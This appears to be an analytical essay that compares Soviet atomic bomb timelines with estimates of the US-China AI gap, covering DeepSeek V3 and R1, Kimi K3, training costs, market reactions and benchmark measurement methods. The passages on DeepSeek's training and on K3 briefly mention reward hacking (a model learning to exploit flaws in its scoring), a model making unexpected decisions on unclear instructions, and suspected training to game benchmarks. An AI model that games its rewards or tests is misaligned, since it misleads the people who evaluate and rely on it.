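- The production reactor, at a closed site in the Urals, reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948.
- A chemical plant began separating plutonium from the reactor's spent uranium at the end of 1948. Plutonium made up only about 0.01 percent of the uranium, or 100 grams in a ton, and each ton took more than 11 tons of nitric acid to process.
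- After several breakdowns, engineers shut the reactor for major repairs in January 1949. They restarted it at the end of March.
- The chemical plant delivered its first product in February. On 14 April metallurgists produced the first small piece of plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams.
- The two plutonium hemispheres for the bomb were ready at the beginning of August, and the test followed on the 29th.

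Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the reactor was closed for a year. He was speaking from memory, and a year-long closure is hard to fit between June 1948 and August 1949, so Shamberg's dates are more likely to be right. By those dates, the shutdown lasted between two and three months, which explains at most half of the programme's six-month delay past its March deadline. If the reactor had kept running and everything else had gone the same way, the test might have taken place in about June 1949.

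### How much espionage saved

The best-known Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team. He was a communist, approached the Soviets himself and refused their money. In June 1945 he gave them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Khariton said in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one.

Fuchs and another Los Alamos physicist, Ted Hall, also warned the Soviets that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another like a shell in a gun. Some plutonium nuclei split without any outside neutron, which would set off the chain reaction too early. A plutonium bomb needs *implosion*, in which explosives around the core squeeze it inwards very fast. The Soviets had no plutonium of their own to test at the time, so they could not have measured this spontaneous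 splitting themselves.

Estimates of the time saved vary:

- Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- Burr writes that intelligence on the American programme saved the Soviets "a year or two".
- The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the Western spies together.
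- Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of somewhere between one and a half and three years.
- Shamberg cites publications that credit the American design with saving a year.
- Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably have managed "in not much longer" without spies.

The sources listed are less independent than they appear, because Burr's figure and Carnegie Quarterly's both come from Holloway's book. The people involved also had something to gain. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers claimed to be the true fathers of the bomb, but Russia's own foreign intelligence service replied in 1994 that espionage had played only "a subsidiary part". In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), Mark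 Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, says the spies helped the Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge".

Gordin argues for a smaller figure because of how the Soviets used the material. It reached them in fragments, often out of date, and none of the documents showed how big anything had to be. Beria did not trust it and had laboratories check it repeatedly. Very few people could see it, and Kurchatov passed on what he had read as his own suggestions. This gave him a reputation for brilliant intuition and left his colleagues to work out the results for themselves.

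The programme's timetable also limits how much time the stolen design can have saved. If the designers had needed an extra year without it, as Shamberg's figure implies, they would have finished in January 1950 instead of January 1949. The plutonium was not ready until August 1949 anyway, so the test would have been delayed by at least five months, and by a full year only if the trials of the parts had taken as long as they did in 1949.

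Spying could have saved two or three years only if it also sped up plutonium production, which it may have done. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 reports from the United States, of which 163 dealt with isotope separation, reactors or the chemistry of uranium, and only ten with designing a uranium bomb. Information about reactors and uranium metal could have saved time in the slowest part of the programme, but nobody has worked out how much. A total saving of one to two years seems reasonable, and three looks high.

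### The Smyth Report, German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb works

The United States also made a good deal public. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had it vetted so that it contained only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years. By that standard, any single fact in the report could have saved Soviet laboratories roughly two years at most. The savings from separate facts would not necessarily add up, because the laboratories could have worked on many of them at once.

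Gordin thinks that public sources like this report were more useful to the Soviets than people assume. The report explained which plants a country needed and the order of the processes. The Soviets could also print and distribute it, while only a few people ever saw the stolen papers. The most specific effect Shamberg credits to the report is the Soviet choice of gaseous diffusion, but that method produced no usable uranium until 1951, too late for the first bomb.

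Much the same is true of the German specialists. About 200 came at first, and by the end of 1948 there were about 300, including skilled workers. Most of those whose work Shamberg describes tried to separate uranium isotopes, and none designed weapons. When the diffusion plant was failing, its managers brought in some of the Germans, but they could not help. The important exception was Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up the production of pure uranium metal for the reactors. After the test, he became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour. Without him the reactors might have started later, but none of these historians says by how much.

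The time the Soviets saved by knowing that a bomb works is even harder to estimate. According to Gordin, the Americans did not settle whether one would work until about 1943, and the Soviets never had to ask. That knowledge probably mattered most to Stalin. He had known about the American project for years but had kept his own small, and within two weeks of Hiroshima he made it a top priority.

The Soviet crash programme took about as long as the Manhattan Project, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The Soviets only matched the American pace despite all these advantages, which gives some idea of how much the war damage and the smaller industrial base slowed them.

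Adding the estimates together probably overstates the time saved, because spies and the Smyth Report often supplied the same facts, and saving time on the design helped little while the plutonium was late. The sum, a year for the German uranium and one or two each for espionage and the Smyth Report, would put an unaided Soviet bomb between 1952 and 1954, which matches the CIA's estimate. Holloway's 1951 or 1952, which leaves out only the espionage, is probably closer to the truth.

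### How the United States found out

The American system for detecting a foreign test was only a few months old. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had given the job to the air force. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for a detection system, fearing an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, though without all the seismic and acoustic instruments its planners wanted. If the Soviets had met their March deadline, the United States might well have missed the test.

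Burr's documents show how the evidence came together after a Geiger counter picked up radioactivity on the filters from the flight of 3 September:

1. The air force warned the British that the air mass was about to pass north of Scotland. Their next routine sampling flight was not until 14 September, so they arranged special ones, which found more debris.
2. Tracerlab, a private contractor, analysed the samples, and Los Alamos checked them independently. Splitting atoms leaves a mixture of radioactive products that decay at different known rates, so chemists can measure what remains and calculate when the splitting happened. Los Alamos put the age at a month or less.
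3. The navy, which had been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April, found the same kinds of debris.
4. On 19 September the air force's detection office concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. A group of experts including Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supported the finding the next day.
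5. On 22 September General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, told the secretary of defense that he believed a bomb had gone off. Truman made his announcement on the 23rd.

Truman told the public of an "atomic explosion" and did not call it a bomb. Some officials found it hard to believe that the Soviets had built a bomb unaided. At the congressional hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how they could have stumbled on the best method "without a little assistance from some place or the other". Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, credited the quality of Soviet science. He was right about the science, but Fuchs's arrest a few months later showed that the Soviets had also had help.

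Hillenkoetter claimed to have been off by only a few months. Representative Chet Holifield defended the CIA better, saying that nobody can order intelligence out of Russia the way one orders groceries.

The Soviet government had not known that the United States could detect a test, and it did not admit to this one. Instead, it tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947.

### More bombs, the hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

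Raymond Franck, an economist at the US Air Force Academy, explains in his foreword to Shamberg's study why the test upset American plans. The strategy of containment, which aimed to stop Soviet expansion without a major war, was supposed to last perhaps 15 years. The United States expected to be the only country with the bomb for most of that time, which would let it rely mainly on diplomacy and economic aid, with the monopoly in the background.

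The US government responded to the test by trying to extend its lead. It built more bombs and began a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and in April 1950 its officials called for a very large increase in military spending in NSC 68. Gordin doubts that the test alone caused all this. He thinks it gave a strong new argument to people who already wanted these things, such as Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller, who had been pressing for a hydrogen bomb.

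A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful. In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed building one, some of them on moral grounds. They recommended more reactors and more ordinary bombs instead. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950 and announced that the work would go ahead.

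Soviet physicists had recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria had done nothing. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Beria asked for draft decrees as soon as newspapers reported Truman's decision to pursue the weapon, and Stalin signed them that same month. Gordin thinks the Soviets would almost certainly have built the weapon anyway. Still, Truman's attempt to extend the American lead seems to have prompted them to start sooner.

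The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb, with a yield of ten megatons, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon of a different design in August 1953 and its equivalent of the American design in November 1955. This three-year lag was a year shorter than the lag for the atomic bomb, even though Holloway found no sign that spies had supplied the design. This is some evidence that Soviet scientists could keep up without espionage, though by 1950 they also had reactors, mines and a weapons laboratory that they had lacked in 1945.

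The bomb also seems to have made Stalin bolder, though he had very few bombs at the time. Burr writes that it encouraged him to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, which led to war in June 1950.

### The stockpiles

In October 1949, air force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, although the Soviet Union had just exploded its only bomb. Within about two months, American officials had gone from expecting the Soviet bomb later than it came to overestimating Soviet nuclear capability. The next Soviet tests did not come until September and October 1951, according to Lobner in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*.

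| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | none | Carnegie Quarterly |
| 1947 | 13 | none | Carnegie Quarterly |
| 1948 | 56 | none | Carnegie Quarterly |
| 1949 | 170 | one, used in the test; plutonium for two more by the end of the year | Department of Energy; Holloway |
| 1950 | 299 | no figure | Department of Energy |
| 1951 | no figure | a handful of deliverable weapons | Burr |
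| 1953 | about 1,000 | production in quantity begins | National Museum of Nuclear Science & History; Burr |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* |

By any count, the American lead in numbers kept growing for years after the monopoly ended. The United States had about 170 more bombs than the Soviet Union in 1949 and over 2,200 more in 1955. Counts for the early years differ a little. American Scientist, for instance, gives about 200 American warheads in 1949.

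The American monopoly had been weaker than it looked. The Soviets knew from Fuchs that the United States had only a few bombs in the first years after the war, too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. Holloway describes a later study by the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that even the arsenal of 1953, about 1,000 atomic bombs, would not have won the United States a war against the Soviet Union that year. By 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert.

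## What surprised people about DeepSeek in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026

Before R1, the usual estimate of the American lead in AI was about two years. In a December 2023 speech covered in Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023), Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said, "We're a couple of years ahead of China," and added, "No way are we gonna let them catch up." Her department ran the export controls, and she was asking Congress for more money to enforce them. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the lead at two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

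Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, agreed with them. Digital Commerce 360 (2024) reported in April that he thought China was "probably two years behind" the top language models, partly because of American limits on chip exports.

The figure had some basis. A researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* had found that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. But this was the lag for a single model, which was already old when Raimondo and Schmidt spoke.

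Some people expected no large gap. In April 2023, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, named three organisations at the forefront of AI: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He said the gap between them was "almost always measured in months, not years" (Li, 2023, *Microsoft President*). In hindsight his estimate looks good, but his reasons look weaker because the company that startled Americans was DeepSeek, not the Beijing Academy. At the Munich Security Conference he again put the American lead at months. According to GZERO Media, he saw no reason to assume that either country could sustain a lead.

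Two of the people who had spoken most confidently changed their minds before R1 came out. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that in November 2024 Schmidt told a Harvard audience the United States was falling behind China, a year after saying the opposite at the same forum. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and "I'm now wrong". He named two Chinese models, one of them Alibaba's Qwen. According to Asia Times, Raimondo, while still in office, came to call export controls "speed bumps" and trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". So the evidence against a two-year lead was available before January 2025, and it had persuaded at least one prominent believer.

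### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek released two models within a month. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first, V3, which came out in December 2024. V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Much of it is divided into many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, which greatly reduces the calculation needed.

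DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process than the longer ones most developers used. It compressed the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market.

R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the type in September 2024 with o1-preview. R1's experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, could already reason, but its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the company built R1 in four stages, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes:

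1. It trained V3's base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It repeated the scoring method it had used for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation. It then trained the base model on the whole set.
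4. It ran a second round of scoring, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The company confined these extra rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

By DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was level with o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8 percent on a 2024 competition to o1's 79.2. It was slightly ahead on one coding test and well behind on another, with 53.3 percent to o1's 61.7. On short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1 percent and o1 scored 47. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 also had some outside support from a blind vote by users, which on 24 January put it in joint first place with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusted for writing style.

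### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's cost figure is the number of hours its chips ran, multiplied by $2, an assumed hourly rent for one H800. The V3 report and the R1 paper together give the full list:

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
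| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The famous $5.6 million is the sum of the first three rows, $5.576 million, so it is the cost of V3, though many people took it for the cost of R1. DeepSeek published the R1 figures later, and they add only $294,000 to the total.

The V3 report states that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. The figure is a rental cost for chips, so it also leaves out salaries. Bank of America called it "misleading" for what it omitted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a fair complaint about how people used the number, but DeepSeek had disclosed the omission.

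Estimates that include other costs are much higher. Jimmy Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, cited outside estimates of about $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the competing company Anthropic, repeated reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Both figures are consistent with the $5.6 million, because discovering how to train a model takes far more chips than training it once.

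How much cheaper V3 was than American models depends on which models are compared. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, quotes Stanford estimates that the computing for training cost $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Those are about 14 and 34 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, which covers the same kind of cost, but both models were older than V3. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was closer to V3 in age, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much.

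Outsiders could not fully check DeepSeek's figure because, as Amodei noted, they could verify the model's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek used to train it. He accepted the figure anyway and disputed only what people were comparing it with.

### Three separate surprises

The reaction to R1 came almost a week after its release. DeepSeek's app topped the App Store charts, and on Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The next morning, before American markets opened, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that investors expected Nvidia to lose about $350 billion in value. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion that day.

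Governments reacted soon afterwards. Taboga recounts that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on 4 February. According to Goodrich, by the middle of the month American lawmakers from both parties wanted restrictions on the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy without a licence.

Brandon Kirk Williams (2025) wrote in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of American AI leadership "collapsed in January 2025", which sums up the mood. People were surprised by R1's capability, by its cost and that China had produced it under export controls. Someone could reasonably have been surprised by only one of these.

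Anyone who believed in a two-year lead had good reason to be surprised by R1's capability, since it came out about four months after o1-preview. It should not have surprised Smith, who had expected a gap of months. Goodrich said in February that the lead Americans had thought was two years now seemed more like three to six months. CSIS noted that, at about the same time as R1's release, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1 on important tests.

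Stocks fell mainly because DeepSeek's models cost so little. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview. Investors reasoned that if a company could train and run a leading model so cheaply, the industry would need fewer chips than they had assumed. But DeepSeek had already published the $5.6 million training cost in December, a month before the crash.

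US export controls appeared to have failed, because a Chinese company had built a leading model despite American efforts to deny China the best chips. On 29 January Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less computing power. The lawmakers who wanted to restrict the H20 had drawn the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success.

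Neither side could prove much from R1. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Goodrich pointed out that controls do not affect chips already exported, and argued that training R1 would have taken longer if Washington had banned the H800 sooner. So R1 showed that the first version of the controls had a large gap, but did not test the version in force by 2025. It does count against Raimondo's promise in December 2023 that the controls would stop China from catching up, because by then DeepSeek could already have bought the chips it needed.

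### Was V3 on the existing trend?

Amodei responded to the surprise about cost by arguing that training had been getting cheaper for years and that DeepSeek had done roughly what anyone should have expected. He had an interest in this conclusion as a competitor and a supporter of export controls, but he gave enough detail for readers to check his argument.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, as researchers found more efficient methods and new chips did more calculation for the money. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore become three to four times cheaper to train over about a year. V3 was worse than Sonnet, and Amodei put the gap at a factor of two, meaning that an American company could have reached V3's level for half of what Sonnet cost. Multiplying four by two, he concluded that a V3 at one-eighth of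 the cost of the American models would be "totally normal" and that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

Amodei's factor of eight is a little generous because it assumes a full year between Sonnet and V3, when by his own dates the gap was seven to ten months. At a fourfold annual fall, costs drop by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, and doubling this for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million, or about $45 million using Amodei's factor. If Sonnet had cost $60 million, V3 would be ahead of the trend by either calculation. Amodei would say only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions, which fits all of these figures.

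So his claim that V3 was at best on trend depends on a number he kept private and a rate he called a guess. But even in the case least favourable to his claim, V3 would be only about 11 times cheaper than Sonnet. The trend and V3's lower quality would account for a factor of 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 would have cost roughly half the expected amount. People who thought DeepSeek had found a way to do for $6 million what cost American companies billions were badly wrong.

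The argument does much less to explain the surprise over capability. If China had been two years behind, no Chinese company should have been close to the trend. Amodei acknowledged this when he wrote that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings had never before been Chinese, and he called the change "geopolitically significant". He estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. That lag is longer than Goodrich's three to six months but less than half of the earlier two-year figure.

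He also thought that turning V3 into R1 had probably cost very little. DeepSeek later published a figure of $294,000, about 5 percent of the cost of V3, which supports this. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" because he expected cheaper training to lead companies to train better models, not to buy fewer chips. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. One company's sales cannot show what would have happened without DeepSeek, but the drop in demand that investors feared did not happen.

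Amodei was less accurate about what would happen next. He called January 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could produce good reasoning models because the method behind o1 and R1 was new and everyone was spending little on it. He expected this to end quickly as the leaders spent more. Instead, the field became more crowded. By mid-2026, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and others in China had all released strong models.

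### What people expected by mid-2026

After R1, published estimates of the lead were much shorter. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind and called a lasting Chinese lead by 2030 unlikely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) put the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. An UnHerd article (1 July 2026) still put Chinese models probably at least a few months behind.

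Chinese researchers did not expect to take the lead soon either. Speakers at the AGI-Next summit, which Tsinghua University hosted before K3 came out, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. They blamed the shortage of computing power, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

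Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Nicholas Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. Elon Musk, he adds, had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that two days after the announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date and put the gap at "a matter of weeks".

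People had learned something by July 2026, since nobody quoted here was still talking about two years. The error also shrank, from about a year and a half among Americans who believed in a two-year lead in January 2025 to about six months among the observers Gordon describes in July 2026. As a proportion of the estimated lead, though, the error may have been just as large. Goodrich cut the old estimate to between an eighth and a quarter of its size, and if Fedasiuk's "weeks" means about a month, he cut the new one to between an eighth and a sixth. Fedasiuk's figure is one analyst's judgment within two days of the announcement, and the length of the gap depends a lot on how one measures it.

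### What was new in K3

K3 was larger than any earlier open-weight model. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as V3, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which passes through 16 of 896 experts. The design also lets later layers of the network directly use the outputs of earlier ones. Christine Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that an AI researcher at New York University praised another change, a form of attention that uses less memory on long texts.

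On release day, developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 came third on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came second to Fable 5 on a test of long business projects that require documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* had described the American advantage in coding agents as large and apparently not closing. K3's result on business projects casts some doubt on that assessment because these projects, though different from coding, also involve long tasks with many steps.

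K3 was less of a bargain than R1 had been. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable 5 and $30 for Sol. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model, so Taboga prefers to compare the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index, which was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. Zhipu's weaker GLM-5.2 cost $712. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compares, producing text at less than half the speed of Fable 5.

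Moonshot conceded more than DeepSeek had. It wrote in its announcement that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol, and that the model could be too eager, making unexpected decisions when instructions were unclear. Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

Sceptics thought the reaction was overdone. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing, because running such a large model well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million a rack. Others suspected that Chinese companies were training their models to do well on tests. That was harder to check on release day, because Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 26 July. By then or soon after, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5,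 which overtook K3 to top the Artificial Analysis index.

### What share prices can show

K3 came with a second sell-off. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares how prices moved around the two releases:

| | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
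| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. In January 2025 investors were worried about demand for chips, and the losses were concentrated among chip companies. Meta, which was building its own AI models, gained. In July 2026 the worst losses in the table were at Chinese companies that sold models much like K3. Taboga argues that investors saw K3 as another strong competitor at the existing price, which hurt companies with little to sell except a model. Shares in Alibaba, which has many other businesses, hardly moved.

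Neither pattern is what we would expect if investors were mainly revising their view of the American lead. A shorter lead doesn't explain well why Zhipu lost a third of its value. It doesn't obviously explain Nvidia's fall either, because a close race can lead American companies to buy more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from a shorter lead, had no publicly traded shares. Taboga found that futures linked to them fell by 5.0 and 1.8 percent in July 2026, but these futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and he warns that thin trading may make their prices less informative.

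Other news also moved prices. Both periods fell during an earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already dropping and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga therefore reports the price changes without claiming how much of them the models caused. Nvidia's fall in 2025 is the easiest to connect to a release because it was so large and matched what investors were saying at the time.

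Share prices are a poor guide even to when news arrived. V3's cost had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, so the crash marks the day investors took it seriously. Investors also reacted little to some important releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking barely moved markets in November 2025. Gordon writes that DeepSeek's V4 shocked markets less in April 2026 than the company's earlier release had, although V4 was cheap, performed near the frontier and could run on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. For a lead that depends on denying China American chips, V4's ability to run on Huawei's chips may matter more than anything in K3.

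## How the gap between American and Chinese AI models is measured

In the spring of 2026, published figures put Chinese AI models 2.7 percent, two months, four months or eight months behind American ones. All of these figures came from real test results. They differ because they are based on different tests and different methods of calculating the gap from the scores.

### Epoch AI's capability index

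Epoch AI, a research group, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical model because a simple average would be unfair when some benchmarks are much harder than others and few AI models have been tested on all of them. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the statistical model estimates one capability number for each AI model and two numbers for each benchmark. The benchmark numbers are the capability needed to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best predict the observed scores.

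Epoch calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and finding when the best American score was last at or below it. Scores within one point count as equal. Epoch repeats this for every day and averages the results. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

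DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out on 20 January 2025 and scored 139.33, the highest Chinese score up to then. It trailed OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.28, but beat o1-mini, the best American model before o1, which scored 136.44. OpenAI had released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1, so the lag was 4.3 months.

Taken literally, though, Epoch's rule gives a gap of only about six and a half weeks, because the American frontier last stood at or below R1's score on the day before o1 came out in early December. That is far below the four-month minimum Epoch reports, so Epoch seems to count from the release of the American model that the Chinese one has matched. Neither choice is clearly wrong. They differ in whether the lead includes the almost three months after o1-mini's release when no American company released anything better.

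The scores also have margins of error that overlap, from 136.87 to 141.20 for R1 and from 140.02 to 143.92 for o1. If the two models were equal, as DeepSeek claimed, the lag was six and a half weeks counting from o1's release. By the literal rule it was zero, because o1 was still the best American model when R1 came out.

In 2026 Epoch AI published a newer figure comparing open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was four months behind on average.

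Epoch's estimates of China's lag, first seven months and later four, are not directly comparable because Epoch changed the rule for deciding when a model had caught up. For the newer figure, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

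The four-month estimate is better compared with Epoch's earlier figure for open-weight models, an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. By that comparison, the gap had grown slightly. Epoch thinks four months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies do not always release their best models.

### CAISI's item response model

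The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The AI models are the students, and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

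p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

An AI model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The statistical model is called *one-parameter* because it describes each task only by its difficulty. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so if one AI model is more capable than another by a given amount, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports capability in points, and every 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. In later reports CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which gives a factor of about 14, so "triple" is probably rounded.

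A factor of this size matters most on hard tasks. When V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance of success, GPT-5.5 has about 60 percent. Few users would notice the difference on a task where V4 Pro has a 90 percent chance and GPT-5.5 has 99 percent.

CAISI then looked for an older American model with a score like V4 Pro's. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

By DeepSeek's own test results, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks. CAISI's results show how much that choice matters:

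| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | school competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
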